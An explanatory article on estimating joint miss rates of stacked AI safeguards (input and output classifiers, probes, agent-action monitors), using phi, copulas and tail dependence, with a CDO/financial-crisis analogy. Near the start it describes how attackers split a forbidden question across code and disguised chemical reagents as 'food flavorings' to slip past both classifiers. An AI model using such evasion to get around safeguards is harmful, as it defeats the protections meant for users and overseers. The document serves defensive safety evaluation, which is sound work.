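# Estimating how often AI safeguards fail together

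## Why does it matter whether safeguards fail together?

Companies add safeguards to the large language models they offer to the public. A safeguard, or layer, is one mechanism that can stop a harmful input, output or action, such as a filter on incoming requests, a guard classifier (a second model that sorts text into allowed and forbidden), a probe that checks the main model's internal activations, or a monitor on an AI agent's actions. A miss is a harmful case that a safeguard lets through. Several safeguards around one model form a stack if harm gets through only when all of them miss it. People often estimate a stack's miss rate by multiplying the miss rates of its layers. This is valid only if the layers fail independently, and researchers did not begin to measure directly whether they do until 2026.

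Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to make a dangerous chemical. An input filter checks the request. If the request passes, the model may still refuse, as it was trained to do. If it answers, an output classifier checks the answer before it reaches the user. The user gets the instructions only if all three safeguards fail. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers managed this against an earlier Anthropic system. They scattered pieces of a forbidden question through a block of computer code, which got it past the input classifier. Then they told the model to reassemble the question and, where necessary, disguise its answer, for instance by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings". The output classifier checked only the answer, which looked like harmless text about food flavorings.

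Engineers call this kind of layering defence in depth, a term from military planning that the nuclear and aviation industries adopted long before AI developers did. The best-known illustration comes from the psychologist James Reason, who compared the layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up.

### From single miss rates to a joint one

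A safeguard's single miss rate is the share of harmful cases it misses when measured alone. The joint miss rate of several safeguards is the share of harmful cases that all of them miss. The conditional miss rate is the share that one safeguard misses among the cases another has missed. For two safeguards, the joint rate always equals the single rate of one times the conditional rate of the other.

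Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's safeguards) succeeded 86% of the time against a model with no classifiers. With classifiers on inputs and outputs, the success rate fell to 4.4%. So the model's own refusal training had a single miss rate of 86%, the whole stack had a joint miss rate of 4.4%, and the classifiers had a conditional miss rate of about 5% (4.4 divided by 86). That 5% applies only to attacks that had already beaten the model, so the classifiers' miss rate on all attacks could be higher or lower.

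The multiplication argument uses the next layer's overall miss rate where it should use the conditional rate, which is how often that layer misses when the earlier ones have missed. This is harmless if the layers are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance that the next will miss too.

If three layers miss 10%, 5% and 2% of harmful requests, then out of 10,000 such requests they miss 1,000, 500 and 200 when each is used alone. If they fail independently, the second layer misses 5% of the 1,000 that got past the first, which leaves 50, and the third misses 2% of those, which leaves one. The joint miss rate is 0.01%. But the third layer's 200 misses could all be among the second layer's 500, and those 500 among the first layer's 1,000. Then 200 requests get through and the joint miss rate is 2%, which is 200 times higher, even though each layer's own miss rate is the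 same. A developer who tests each layer separately, however carefully, can't tell which case applies.

The difference between independent and correlated failures grows with the number of safeguards. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together one time in ten billion if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the techniques add no protection.

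### Phi and the range of the joint rate

For two layers there is an exact formula that covers everything between these extremes. Write p₁ and p₂ for the single miss rates. Then:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ × √( p₁(1−p₁) × p₂(1−p₂) )

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) uses this identity to work out when stacking safeguards helps. For each layer, every harmful case is scored 1 if the layer missed it and 0 if the layer caught it, and φ (phi) is the ordinary correlation between the two layers' scores. The square root rescales that correlation into a share of cases. When φ is 0, the second term vanishes and only the plain product remains. A positive φ adds to that product, and a negative φ subtracts from it.

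Here is what the formula gives for the layers that miss 10% and 5%, again with 10,000 harmful requests.

| Requests both layers miss | Joint miss rate | Share of the 10% layer's misses that the 5% layer also misses | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | −0.08 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 5% | 0 |
| 100 | 1% | 10% | 0.08 |
| 250 | 2.5% | 25% | 0.31 |
| 500 | 5% | 50% | 0.69 |

A phi of only 0.08 doubles the joint miss rate. The relative effect grows as the layers miss fewer cases. If two layers each miss 1% of cases, a phi of 0.1 makes the joint miss rate about eleven times what multiplication predicts. Out of a million harmful requests, about 1,090 would get through both layers, where the developer expected 100. The second layer would still stop most of the 10,000 that the first one missed, but a correlation that social scientists might consider negligible would have made the developer's estimate of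 the remaining harm far too low.

The bottom row shows the highest phi this pair can reach. Phi equals 1 only if the two columns are identical, which is impossible when one has 1,000 misses and the other has 500. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) gives the maximum phi as √( p₁(1−p₂) / (p₂(1−p₁)) ), where p₁ is the smaller miss rate and p₂ the larger. The maximum is 0.69 for rates of 5% and 10%, and 0.43 for rates of 2% and 10%. A phi of 0.43 therefore means complete overlap for the second pair of rates but only partial overlap for the first.

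Yang's own data contain a pair with nearly the same phi and far less overlap. Yang tested gates that approve or block the actions an AI agent proposes, including several language models acting as judges. Two of these judges each missed 10.5% of the actions that a gate should have blocked. Multiplying their rates predicts that both would miss 1.1%, but both missed 5.2%. By the formula, that is a phi of about 0.43, and because their individual rates are equal, it means they shared about half their misses. The accuracy of multiplication depends on the pair, since it came much closer for one of the judges and a set of fixed text-matching rules that missed 13.4%, predicting a joint rate of 1.4% when the observed rate was 1.3%.

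When nobody has measured phi, the single rates still confine the joint rate to a range:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ joint miss rate ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

The upper end is the better layer's miss rate, because every case that both layers miss is one that the better layer misses. The lower end is above zero only when the layers are weak enough that their miss rates add up to more than 100%. If one layer misses 86% of attacks and another misses 30%, the total is 116%, so at least 16% of attacks must get past both. For layers that miss 10% and 5%, the joint miss rate can be anywhere from zero to 5%. The product, 0.5%, is in that range, but the two rates alone don't show that it is the correct value. With three or more layers, the upper end is still the smallest single miss rate, and it is the only figure that a developer can guarantee from separate tests.

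Alotaibi and Ahmed caution that the formula describes two layers judging the same input side by side, while a deployed stack usually runs in sequence. A layer that rewrites the prompt, or adds an instruction to it, changes what the next layer receives. If a tester runs each layer separately on the original prompt, the verdicts may therefore not match those in deployment.

### What a correlated layer is still worth

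A second layer whose failures are correlated with the first layer's still helps whenever it catches something the first layer missed. Alotaibi and Ahmed express its benefit as p₁ × (1 − c), where p₁ is the first layer's miss rate and c is the second layer's miss rate on what the first one missed.

Correlation changes how much an added layer helps. If the 5% layer is placed behind the 10% layer and the two fail independently, the new layer catches 950 of the 1,000 requests that used to get through. If their failures overlap completely, it still catches 500, since it misses only 500 requests in total. Adding a better layer to a worse one therefore always reduces the number of requests that get through, but adding a worse layer to a better one may not. If the 10% layer also misses everything the 5% layer misses, putting it behind the 5% layer changes nothing. In the three-layer example with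 complete overlap, the developer could switch off the 10% and 5% layers and the same 200 requests would get through.

A layer that adds no protection still adds computing costs, and it annoys users by refusing some harmless requests, as every safeguard does. These false refusals add up across the stack. A developer therefore needs to know what each layer catches that the others miss, which can't be worked out from that layer's miss rate alone.

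### Rates belong to a set of inputs

A miss rate is the share of a set of harmful cases that a safeguard misses, so it depends on which cases are in the set. Anthropic's 86% is the share of jailbreak attempts that the bare model answered, not the share of all dangerous questions people asked it.

The miss rate of Yang's text-matching rules varied widely between collections of cases. It averaged 13.4% over 560 actions from three collections. The rules missed 6.1% on one collection, whose authors had added rules whenever a case exposed a gap. They missed 52.9% on another, which covered areas the rules didn't target, such as cloud credentials and software supply chains. The rules were the same each time, and no one had tried to evade them. Phi and the joint rate also depend on the collection, so Yang presents every figure as describing these collections, not the worst case. An attacker who adapts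 the input to the safeguards in place creates another collection, on which the safeguards usually perform much worse.

Miss rates for individual safeguards therefore can't be combined if they come from different tests. If one vendor reports a 5% miss rate on its own benchmark and another reports 2% on a different one, multiplying the two rates doesn't give the joint miss rate on either benchmark, even if the safeguards fail independently.

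### The published case for layering

Developers mostly make a modest case for layering safeguards. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* takes aerospace, nuclear power and autonomous vehicles as models, and argues that every defence would have to fail before an incident could occur. It says each safeguard has "unique strengths and gaps". The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) gives much the same reason, that if one safeguard fails, others may still succeed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), which describes practice among the industry body's member companies, calls mitigations "complementary layers of protection". These statements are true of almost any stack, because they require only that the layers differ in some way, and they don't give a joint miss rate.

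Verma and colleagues go further in their survey of attacks on language models, *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024). They expect stacked guardrails to work because the mistakes of different defences are "likely to be uncorrelated". The multiplication argument depends on this premise, but the survey offers no measurement to support it. Alotaibi and Ahmed single out this passage and object that such claims are based on how different the mechanisms look. Safeguards that work in different ways can still fail on the same requests.

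Dung and Mai argue that the whole value of defence in depth depends on how correlated the failures are, and they compare seven alignment techniques to look for conditions that would make several fail at once. The textbook *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives an illustrative example in which a model refuses 60% of one type of attack, an input classifier stops 70% and an output filter stops 50%, so 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6%, gets through. It warns that this calculation assumes independence, and that layers built on the same family of models, or unable to parse the same language, tend to fail together. It still defends the calculation as a starting point because it shows which attacks only one layer guards against. That seems right as long as nobody treats the 6% as a measurement.

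The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers test safeguards both individually and in combination, and that some have begun to use the results to estimate the remaining risk. Cunningham and colleagues compared safeguards directly by running a probe and two external classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from people hired to attack the system. The rank correlation (a measure of how similarly two safeguards' scores ordered the exchanges) was lower between the probe and the larger classifier than between the two classifiers. Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier also let through fewer attacks than using either alone.

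This is real evidence that a probe complements a classifier, and it comes from a developer with a strong incentive to get the answer right, but it doesn't give a joint miss rate. The combined system averages two scores, whereas a stack blocks a request if any layer flags it. In the version that Anthropic built for production, the classifier receives only the exchanges that the probe has flagged, so it can't catch what the probe misses. Rank correlation also covers the whole range of scores, from the most blatant attacks to the best disguised. Joint misses happen at the disguised end, where both scores are too low to flag the attack. Two safeguards that rank most attacks differently may still both give low scores to the same well-disguised ones, a possibility that statisticians study as tail dependence.

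## What is tail dependence, and how does it differ from correlation?

Many safeguards give each input a suspicion score and block it if the score reaches a threshold. Four of the seven safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested work this way: a filter that looks for improbable wording, a statistic on unusual tokens, and two probes. Such a safeguard misses a harmful input when the input's score falls below the threshold. If we plot each harmful input with one safeguard's score on the horizontal axis and another's on the vertical axis, the inputs that both miss lie in the bottom left corner, which statisticians call the joint lower tail.

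Tail dependence describes how two safeguards' scores move together when both are low enough to miss a harmful input, whereas correlation describes how they move together across all harmful inputs. If each safeguard misses 1% of harmful inputs, both catch at least 98% of them, so the correlation depends mostly on those inputs.

### Ranks and copulas

Scores from different safeguards come in different units. A probe might return a probability, while a filter returns an average log-likelihood. To make the scores comparable, we convert them to ranks. For each safeguard, we sort the harmful inputs by score, from least to most suspicious, and divide each input's position by the number of inputs. Out of 10,000 inputs, the one with the 100th lowest score gets a rank of 0.01. We call the ranks from the two safeguards U₁ and U₂. Each is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a safeguard with a single miss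 rate of 1% misses the inputs ranked 0.01 or lower.

A copula is a function C(u, v) that gives the share of inputs for which U₁ is at most u and U₂ is at most v. If u and v are the two safeguards' individual miss rates, C(u, v) is their joint miss rate. Independent safeguards have the copula C(u, v) = uv, which is the multiplication rule. If the worse safeguard misses every input that the better one misses, C(u, v) is the smaller of u and v.

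Abe Sklar proved in 1959 that every joint distribution of two variables can be split into the two separate distributions and a copula. The joint distribution function is F(x, y) = C(F₁(x), F₂(y)), where F₁ and F₂ are the distribution functions of the separate variables and C is the copula. Sklar's theorem also establishes that the copula is unique if both variables are continuous, and that any copula can join any two separate distributions into a valid joint one (Geenens, 2019, *An essay on copula modelling for discrete random vectors*). A developer could therefore know the exact distribution of each safeguard's scores and still know nothing about the copula.

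Developers usually set u and v indirectly, by choosing thresholds that keep false refusals tolerable. For example, Alotaibi and Ahmed set their four scored safeguards to block 1% of 805 general instructions. The number of harmful inputs each safeguard then misses depends on how those inputs score.

### The limit and the deployed threshold

The lower tail dependence coefficient, written λ, is

λ = limit, as u goes to 0, of P(U₂ ≤ u | U₁ ≤ u) = limit, as u goes to 0, of C(u, u)/u

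The conditional probability is the chance that the second safeguard ranks an input in its lowest fraction u, given that the first one did. If this probability approaches zero as u approaches zero, the safeguards are independent in the limit, no matter how correlated they are elsewhere. If it approaches 0.25, about a quarter of the inputs the first safeguard misses also get past the second, even when each misses very few inputs.

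A deployed safeguard operates at a particular threshold rather than at this limit, so its developer needs the conditional probability at that threshold. Manner and Segers (2009), in *Tails of correlation mixtures of elliptical copulas*, write this probability as λ(u) and argue that it can be more informative than the limit when the two are far apart. When the safeguards each miss a share u, λ(u) is the conditional miss rate from the previous section, and the joint miss rate is u × λ(u). *Calculating and communicating tail association and the risk of extreme loss* (2012) likewise proposes a "coefficient of finite tail dependence" as a practical measure. The limit is still useful for predicting what will happen if the developer makes both thresholds much stricter than any tested.

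### The one-factor Gaussian model

The simplest model of correlated scores gives every input one hidden quantity that affects both safeguards:

Z₁ = √r × F + √(1−r) × e₁

Z₂ = √r × F + √(1−r) × e₂

Here F, e₁ and e₂ are independent draws from the standard normal distribution. F is how suspicious the input looks to both safeguards, and e₁ and e₂ are what each picks up alone. The number r, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between Z₁ and Z₂. A safeguard misses the input if its Z falls below a cut-off c, which is −2.33 for a safeguard that misses 1% of inputs. Banks used the same model for loans, with a default in place of a miss.

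For inputs with the same F, the two safeguards fail independently. Each misses with probability

p(F) = Φ( (c − √r × F) / √(1−r) )

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Take r = 0.5. For a typical harmful input, with F = 0, each safeguard misses about 0.05% of the time. At F = −2 each misses about 10% of the time, and at F = −3 about 39%. Multiplication is correct at each of these values, so both miss about 15% of inputs with F = −3. The joint miss rate is the average of p(F)² over all inputs, which is about 0.13%. Multiplying the overall rates gives 0.01%, because it squares the average of p(F) when it should average the squares.

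The copula of Z₁ and Z₂ is called the Gaussian copula. It can apply even if the safeguards' actual scores aren't normally distributed, because rescaling each safeguard's scores without changing their order leaves the copula unchanged.

### Why the Gaussian copula has no tail dependence

Suppose the first safeguard's Z₁ is some very low value z. In the Gaussian model, Z₂ is then normally distributed around r × z, which is less extreme than z. For Z₂ to be as low as z, it must fall below its own average by

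|z| × √( (1−r) / (1+r) )

standard deviations. With r = 0.5 and z = −2.33, which is the cut-off for the lowest 1% of inputs, that is 1.34 standard deviations, and it happens about 9% of the time. With z = −3.72, the cut-off for the lowest 0.01%, it is 2.15 standard deviations, and it happens 1.6% of the time. The required distance grows without limit as z gets lower, so the probability goes to zero. This is true for any r below 1. A correlation of 0.99 only makes the decline slower.

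The Student t copula removes this decline with one change. It divides both Z₁ and Z₂ by the same random positive number S. When S happens to be close to zero, both values become extreme together. A parameter ν, called the degrees of freedom, controls how much S varies. For low ν it varies a lot, and as ν grows the t copula approaches the Gaussian one. Its tail dependence coefficient is

λ = 2 × t( −√(ν+1) × √(1−ρ) / √(1+ρ) )

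where ρ is the correlation parameter, corresponding to r above, and t is the distribution function of Student's t distribution with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. For ν = 4 and ρ = 0.5, λ is about 0.25. With ρ = 0 it is still about 0.08, so two scores can be uncorrelated and yet have dependent tails.

For safeguards, S might represent how familiar an input is, if unfamiliar inputs make both scores vary widely. This is only an illustration. The t copula makes both scores unusually high together as often as unusually low together, which may not be true of real safeguards.

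### The same correlation with different joint miss rates

If two safeguards each miss 1% of harmful inputs and are independent, both miss the same input 0.01% of the time, or 100 times in a million. With a Gaussian copula and a correlation of 0.5, numerical integration gives a joint miss rate of 0.129%, or about 1,290 in a million. A t copula with the same correlation and 4 degrees of freedom gives 0.288%, or about 2,880 in a million.

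The 0.5 is a correlation between scores, not phi, which is 0.12 for the Gaussian copula and 0.28 for the t copula. A developer who used 0.5 as phi would predict a joint miss rate of about 0.5%, which is too high for both copulas.

The Clayton copula concentrates its dependence in the lower tail:

C(u, v) = ( u^(−θ) + v^(−θ) − 1 )^(−1/θ)

The Clayton copula's tail dependence coefficient is 2^(−1/θ), so a higher θ means stronger tail dependence. Flipping the copula, so that low ranks become high ones, moves the dependence to the most suspicious inputs and leaves almost none among the misses.

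A fair comparison of these copulas should give them the same overall correlation. Kendall's tau is a suitable measure because it uses only ranks. It is the share of pairs of inputs that both safeguards rank in the same order, minus the share that they rank in opposite orders. Tau is one third for Gaussian and t copulas with a correlation of 0.5, and for a Clayton copula with θ = 1, whether or not it is flipped. The table shows how often the second safeguard misses an input that the first one missed, when both have the same individual miss rate.

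| Copula | Single miss rate 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Clayton, upside down | 18% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% | 0% |
| Gaussian | 32% | 13% | 5% | 2% | 0% |
| t, 4 degrees of freedom | 38% | 29% | 26% | 26% | 25% |
| Clayton | 53% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

When each safeguard alone has a miss rate of 1%, the four correlated copulas give joint miss rates from 0.02% to 0.50%, a 25-fold range. Yet under all four copulas, the two safeguards put exactly two thirds of all pairs of inputs in the same order.

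The Gaussian and t rows also show why tests of weak safeguards are a poor way to predict how often strong ones fail together. When each safeguard misses 10%, the two copulas give similar results, 32% and 38%, and a small test couldn't distinguish between them. When each misses 0.1%, the t copula's result is about five times higher.

Riasat (2026) raises a related problem in *When Marginals Match but Structure Fails*. A generative model that produces synthetic data can reproduce the distribution of every variable exactly and still get the relationships between them wrong. Riasat proposes comparing covariances (correlations that haven't been adjusted for each variable's spread) as an extra check, but notes that this check doesn't cover tail dependence. Replacing a t copula with a Gaussian one can cause severe errors in the estimated probability of joint extremes.

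### Dependence that fades slowly

The coefficient λ is zero for independent safeguards and for a Gaussian pair with a correlation of 0.9, although the Gaussian pair would share many misses at any realistic threshold. The statisticians Anthony Ledford and Jonathan Tawn introduced a second coefficient, η (eta), to separate such cases. As Manner and Segers explain, it describes how fast the joint miss rate falls as the single miss rates do:

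C(u, u) = u^(1/η) × L(u)

The factor L(u) changes much more slowly than any power of u. For independent safeguards, η is 1/2, which makes the joint rate u². For a Gaussian copula with correlation r, η is (1 + r)/2. If λ is above zero, η must be 1, and the joint rate falls only as fast as u.

A developer can use η to estimate how much stricter thresholds will reduce joint misses. Suppose both single miss rates fall tenfold. The joint miss rate falls a hundredfold if the safeguards are independent, but only about tenfold if their tails are dependent. For a Gaussian pair with a correlation of 0.5, η is 0.75, so the joint rate should fall about 22-fold. It actually falls about 24-fold when the single miss rates drop from 1% to 0.1%, because L(u) also changes a little.

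Some authors use a rescaled version, χ̄ = 2η − 1 (read "chi-bar"), which is 0 for independent safeguards, equals the correlation for a Gaussian copula, and is 1 when the tails are dependent. Both λ and χ̄ are needed, because χ̄ measures how slowly the dependence fades when λ is zero, and λ measures how much of it remains when χ̄ is 1.

Manner and Segers found a case that falls between these two. They studied financial returns whose correlation changes over time, and proved that, for correlations between 0 and 1, such changes can only increase the chance of joint extremes compared with a correlation fixed at its average. For a Gaussian copula whose correlation can come arbitrarily close to 1, λ is still zero but η is 1. They call this "near asymptotic dependence".

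The same mathematics applies if the correlation between two safeguards varies with the kind of input. Suppose it is 0.2 on half of all harmful inputs and 0.8 on the other half, and each safeguard misses 1% of both kinds. The average correlation is 0.5, for which the Gaussian copula gives a joint miss rate of 0.13%. But the joint miss rates on the two halves are 0.03% and 0.38%, which average to 0.21%. A developer who measured a single correlation across all the inputs would underestimate the joint miss rate by more than a third, even if the Gaussian copula were right for each kind of input.

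### Estimating tail dependence from ranked scores

To estimate tail dependence from two safeguards' scores on n harmful inputs, researchers usually take the i inputs that each safeguard ranks lowest, count how many appear in both lists, and divide by i. If n is 1,000, i is 50, and 14 inputs are in both lists, the estimate is 0.28. Choosing i is difficult because the estimate varies a lot from sample to sample when i is small, while a large i includes inputs from outside the tail, where the dependence may be different, and this biases the estimate.

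*Nonparametric estimator of the tail dependence coefficient* (Garcin and Nicolas, 2021) derives formulas for both errors. The bias is C(α, α)/α − λ, where α = i/n is the share of inputs that each list includes, and the variance is inversely proportional to n. Collecting more inputs while keeping α the same therefore reduces the variance but not the bias.

For the Clayton copula in the table, where λ is 0.50, their formulas give a standard error of about 0.14 when the estimate uses the lowest 10 inputs out of 1,000. With the lowest 100, the standard error drops to 0.04 and the bias is only 0.03, so the longer list is better. For the Gaussian copula in the table, using the lowest 100 would be a bad choice, because the estimate would average about 0.32 when the true limit is zero. The best cut-off therefore depends on the copula, which the developer doesn't know. Garcin and Nicolas therefore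 fit a Clayton copula, or a Gumbel copula (which has dependence in the upper tail), to the extreme observations and choose the cut-off that minimises the expected squared error under that fit.

An older method is to plot the estimate against i and look for a flat stretch, because the estimate should stop changing once i is inside the tail. Frahm, Junker and Schmidt (2005), in *Estimating the tail-dependence coefficient*, turned this into an algorithm and tested it alongside other methods on simulated data. They used four distributions, all with a Kendall's tau of one third. Three had an upper tail dependence coefficient of 0.44, and the fourth had no tail dependence.

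On the fourth distribution, which has no tail dependence, every method they tried gave average estimates between 0.12 and 0.36, on samples of 250 to 5,000 observations. One method averaged 0.36 at every sample size, and its standard deviation with 5,000 observations was only 0.01, so a small standard deviation didn't mean the estimate was accurate. The methods did better when tail dependence was present, averaging between 0.40 and 0.57 on t-distributed data with a true coefficient of 0.44.

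In another example, Frahm and colleagues drew 2,000 points from a mixture of two normal distributions, which has no tail dependence, and 2,000 from a distribution with a tail dependence coefficient of 0.64. The two plots looked much alike, as did the estimates at every cut-off. They recommend testing for tail dependence before estimating it, and using several estimators on the same data. They also warn against fitting a standard distribution to each variable instead of using ranks. When they fitted normal distributions to data with heavier tails, the visible signs of tail dependence nearly disappeared.

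These problems arise from estimating a limit that no finite sample reaches. Estimating λ(u) at a deployed threshold is easier. If the lists contain exactly the inputs that each safeguard misses at that threshold, the count has no bias of this kind, because the developer wants to know λ(u) at that threshold rather than its limit. For example, Manner and Segers simulated data from Gaussian copulas with a varying correlation, then fitted a t copula with a fixed correlation. The fitted model's average error in λ(0.01) was below 0.1, but it overestimated the limit by as much as 0.30.

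Sampling error is still a serious problem at a deployed threshold. Alotaibi and Ahmed used 100 harmful prompts. If each safeguard missed 1% of harmful prompts, a set of that size would contain about one miss per safeguard and most likely no joint misses.

### When safeguards return only yes or no

The guard model that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested returns a category rather than a score. With two such safeguards, every harmful input falls into one of four cells: both miss it, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. The developer can still compute the joint miss rate and phi, but the data do not determine the copula.

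The reason, Geenens explains, is that Sklar's theorem guarantees a single copula only for continuous variables. For two yes-or-no variables, the data fix C(u, v) at only one informative point, where u and v are the two single miss rates, and countless copulas pass through that point. Even if the joint miss rate equals the product of the single miss rates, the copula could be the independent one or one with strong dependence elsewhere. *Identifiability and inference for copula-based semiparametric models for random vectors* (2023) reaches the same conclusion about fitting a copula to a two-by-two table. Any sufficiently flexible family will fit exactly, so the choice of family has no effect on the calculation, and the fitted parameter has no meaning.

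The four cells must add up to 100%, and the two single miss rates fix two more quantities, which leaves one number to describe all the dependence. Geenens favours the odds ratio:

odds ratio = (both miss × neither misses) / (only the first misses × only the second misses)

The odds ratio is 1 for independent safeguards. In the worked example above, with single miss rates of 1%, it is about 17 for the Gaussian copula and 56 for the t copula. Its possible range, unlike phi's, doesn't depend on the single miss rates.

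A developer who has only the safeguards' verdicts at one threshold can't reliably predict how often both will miss at another. Suppose two safeguards each miss 1% of harmful inputs and both miss 0.288%. A t copula with a correlation of 0.5 and a Gaussian copula with a correlation of about 0.72 both fit these figures. If the developer makes each safeguard strict enough to miss only 0.1%, the predicted joint miss rate is 0.026% under the t copula and 0.018% under the Gaussian. The relative gap widens as the thresholds get stricter, and collecting more verdicts at the original threshold can't show which prediction is right.

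Scores would help, because they show how close each safeguard came to missing the inputs it caught. A developer who runs a guard model directly can often get a score from the probability that the model assigns to the word "unsafe". Scores that take only a few values, such as a judge's rating from 1 to 5, have a milder form of the same problem. Statisticians sometimes break the ties by adding random noise. This produces a unique copula, but Geenens objects that it is an arbitrary choice among all those that fit the data.

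## How did misjudged correlation lead finance to underestimate joint losses?

Before the financial crisis of 2007–2008, banks sold investments that would lose money only if many loans defaulted together. Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely debts are to go unpaid, gave many of these investments their top grade, AAA. To do so, they had to estimate how often many loans would fail at once, mostly from data on how often single loans failed. Many of their estimates were far too low. A developer who estimates a stack's joint miss rate from single miss rates has the same estimation problem.

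### How a CDO works

Finance underestimated joint losses in collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. To create a CDO, a bank pools loans or bonds in a separate company, which sells investors claims on the pool's payments. These claims, called tranches, take losses in a set order. When loans default, the junior tranche absorbs the losses until it has nothing left, followed by the mezzanine tranche and then the senior tranche. Junior investors get the highest interest in return for taking the first losses.

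*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) explains the effect with two bonds that each have a 10% chance of paying nothing and otherwise pay $1. The senior tranche pays $1 unless both bonds default, which happens 1% of the time if the bonds are independent and 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated. The same arithmetic applies to a stack of two safeguards that each miss 10% of harmful inputs, and the paper's formula for default correlation is the formula for phi.

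A slightly larger pool illustrates the cases between these extremes. Suppose a CDO holds ten one-year loans of $1 million each, and a loan that defaults pays nothing. The junior tranche takes the first $1 million of losses, the mezzanine tranche takes the next $2 million, and the senior tranche takes the rest, so it loses money only if at least four loans default. One year in ten is a bad year for the economy. Within any given year the loans default independently, but they may all be more likely to default in a bad year.

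| Default rate in good years | Default rate in bad years | Correlation between two loans' defaults | Junior loses money | Mezzanine loses money | Senior loses money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0 | 40% | 8.6% | 0.10% |
| 3% | 23% | 0.08 | 33% | 10.2% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 32% | 0.17 | 26% | 10.2% | 4.0% |

Each loan has a 5% chance of default in every row, but a correlation of 0.08 makes the senior tranche 18 times as likely to lose money. The junior tranche becomes safer because defaults cluster in bad years, leaving more years with none.

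Coval and colleagues reproduce the default rates that the rating agency Fitch associated with each grade of corporate bond. On that scale, a senior tranche with a 0.10% chance of losing money would be rated about AA, one step below the top. At 1.8%, it would be in the BB range, which is "junk" (below investment grade). Many investors, such as pension funds, could buy little or no junk, so the assumed correlation could determine whether a tranche found buyers. By 2007, about 60% of all structured products (CDOs and similar securities) were rated AAA, compared with less than 1% of corporate bonds.

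### What David Li proposed

Banks and rating agencies mostly estimated these probabilities with Gaussian copula models. MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *‘The Formula That Killed Wall Street’*, trace the models' history through documents and 114 interviews. Oldrich Vasicek, a probability theorist, built the first one between 1987 and 1991 for pools of company loans. He had almost no data on how companies' fortunes moved together, so he used the most familiar option, the normal distribution. J.P. Morgan released a similar system, CreditMetrics, in 1997. Both models covered a single period and did not estimate when within it a company would default.

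David Li, who had trained in actuarial science, filled this gap. Actuaries had already used copulas to price annuities for married couples, because the death of one spouse raises the other's risk of dying. Li treated a company's default like a death. In *On Default Correlation* (2000), he first works out each company's chance of defaulting in each future year from the market price of its debt. He then uses a copula to combine these separate forecasts into a joint distribution, from which a computer draws many sets of default times. An investment's value is its average payoff over these draws, discounted to the present.

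Li stated explicitly that separate forecasts of each company's default don't determine how likely the companies are to default together. The paper describes several copulas and uses the Gaussian in its examples. Li showed that CreditMetrics was already using a Gaussian copula without calling it one, so the new model could use CreditMetrics' correlations between companies' asset values directly. The paper therefore contains no new evidence about how often companies default together.

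The assumed correlation greatly affected a contract's calculated value. In one of Li's examples, a contract pays $1 if any of five companies defaults within two years. It is worth $0.58 if the companies are independent and $0.16 if they are perfectly correlated.

Nobody can observe the value of a company's assets directly, so in the late 1990s modellers commonly used the correlation between share prices in place of the correlation between asset values, according to MacKenzie and Spears's companion article, *‘A device for being able to book P&L’* (2014). Share prices are available every day, but most days are ordinary. A textbook of the time also objected that the substitution had no theoretical justification.

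Rating agencies had even less evidence about the correlation between mortgage-backed securities, so they relied largely on judgement. When Standard & Poor's introduced its Gaussian copula system in 2001, it assumed a correlation of 0.3 between two securities backed by the same kind of mortgage, the same figure it used for two companies in the same industry.

### Why calm years understate dependence

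Suppose the middle row of the table describes the real world, and an analyst has ten years of records. There is a 35% chance that none of those years was a bad one. In that case, the analyst would see loans defaulting 3% of the time, with no correlation between them, and would estimate that the senior tranche loses money about 0.015% of the time. The true figure is 1.8%. Looking at more loans from the same ten years wouldn't help, because the records still wouldn't include a bad year.

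Securities backed by subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit) dated only from the 1990s, so mortgage analysts had only a short history to work from. MacKenzie and Spears point out that the analysts' records covered one fairly mild recession and almost continuously rising house prices. Coval and colleagues quote an investor's account of a March 2007 call in which Fitch's staff said their model assumed that house prices would keep rising by a few per cent a year. The staff said that the model would break down completely if prices fell by 1% to 2% a year for an extended period, and that the damage might reach AA or AAA tranches.

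A longer record would have improved the estimate of correlation, but modellers would still have had to choose a copula. Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann warned before the crisis that risk managers needed to look beyond correlation. In *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (online edition 2010), they explain that correlation is a natural measure for risks whose joint distribution is normal or otherwise "elliptical", but can mislead for other risks. Even within the elliptical family, whose copulas include the Gaussian and the t, correlation alone does not determine how likely extreme losses are to occur together.

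### The correlation skew

Traders could soon check the model against market prices. In 2003 and 2004, banks created standard CDOs based on fixed lists of companies, and investors could readily buy and sell the tranches. Traders could then enter a tranche's price into a Gaussian copula model and solve for the correlation that would produce it. All the tranches of a CDO depend on the same companies, so they should all have given the same correlation.

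MacKenzie and Spears report that matching the price of the most senior tranche always required a higher correlation than matching the prices of the mezzanine tranches, a pattern traders called the correlation skew. When the Gaussian copula model used the correlation that fitted the mezzanine tranches, it made the most senior tranche look safer than its price implied. This is what we would expect if the model gave too little weight to many companies defaulting at once.

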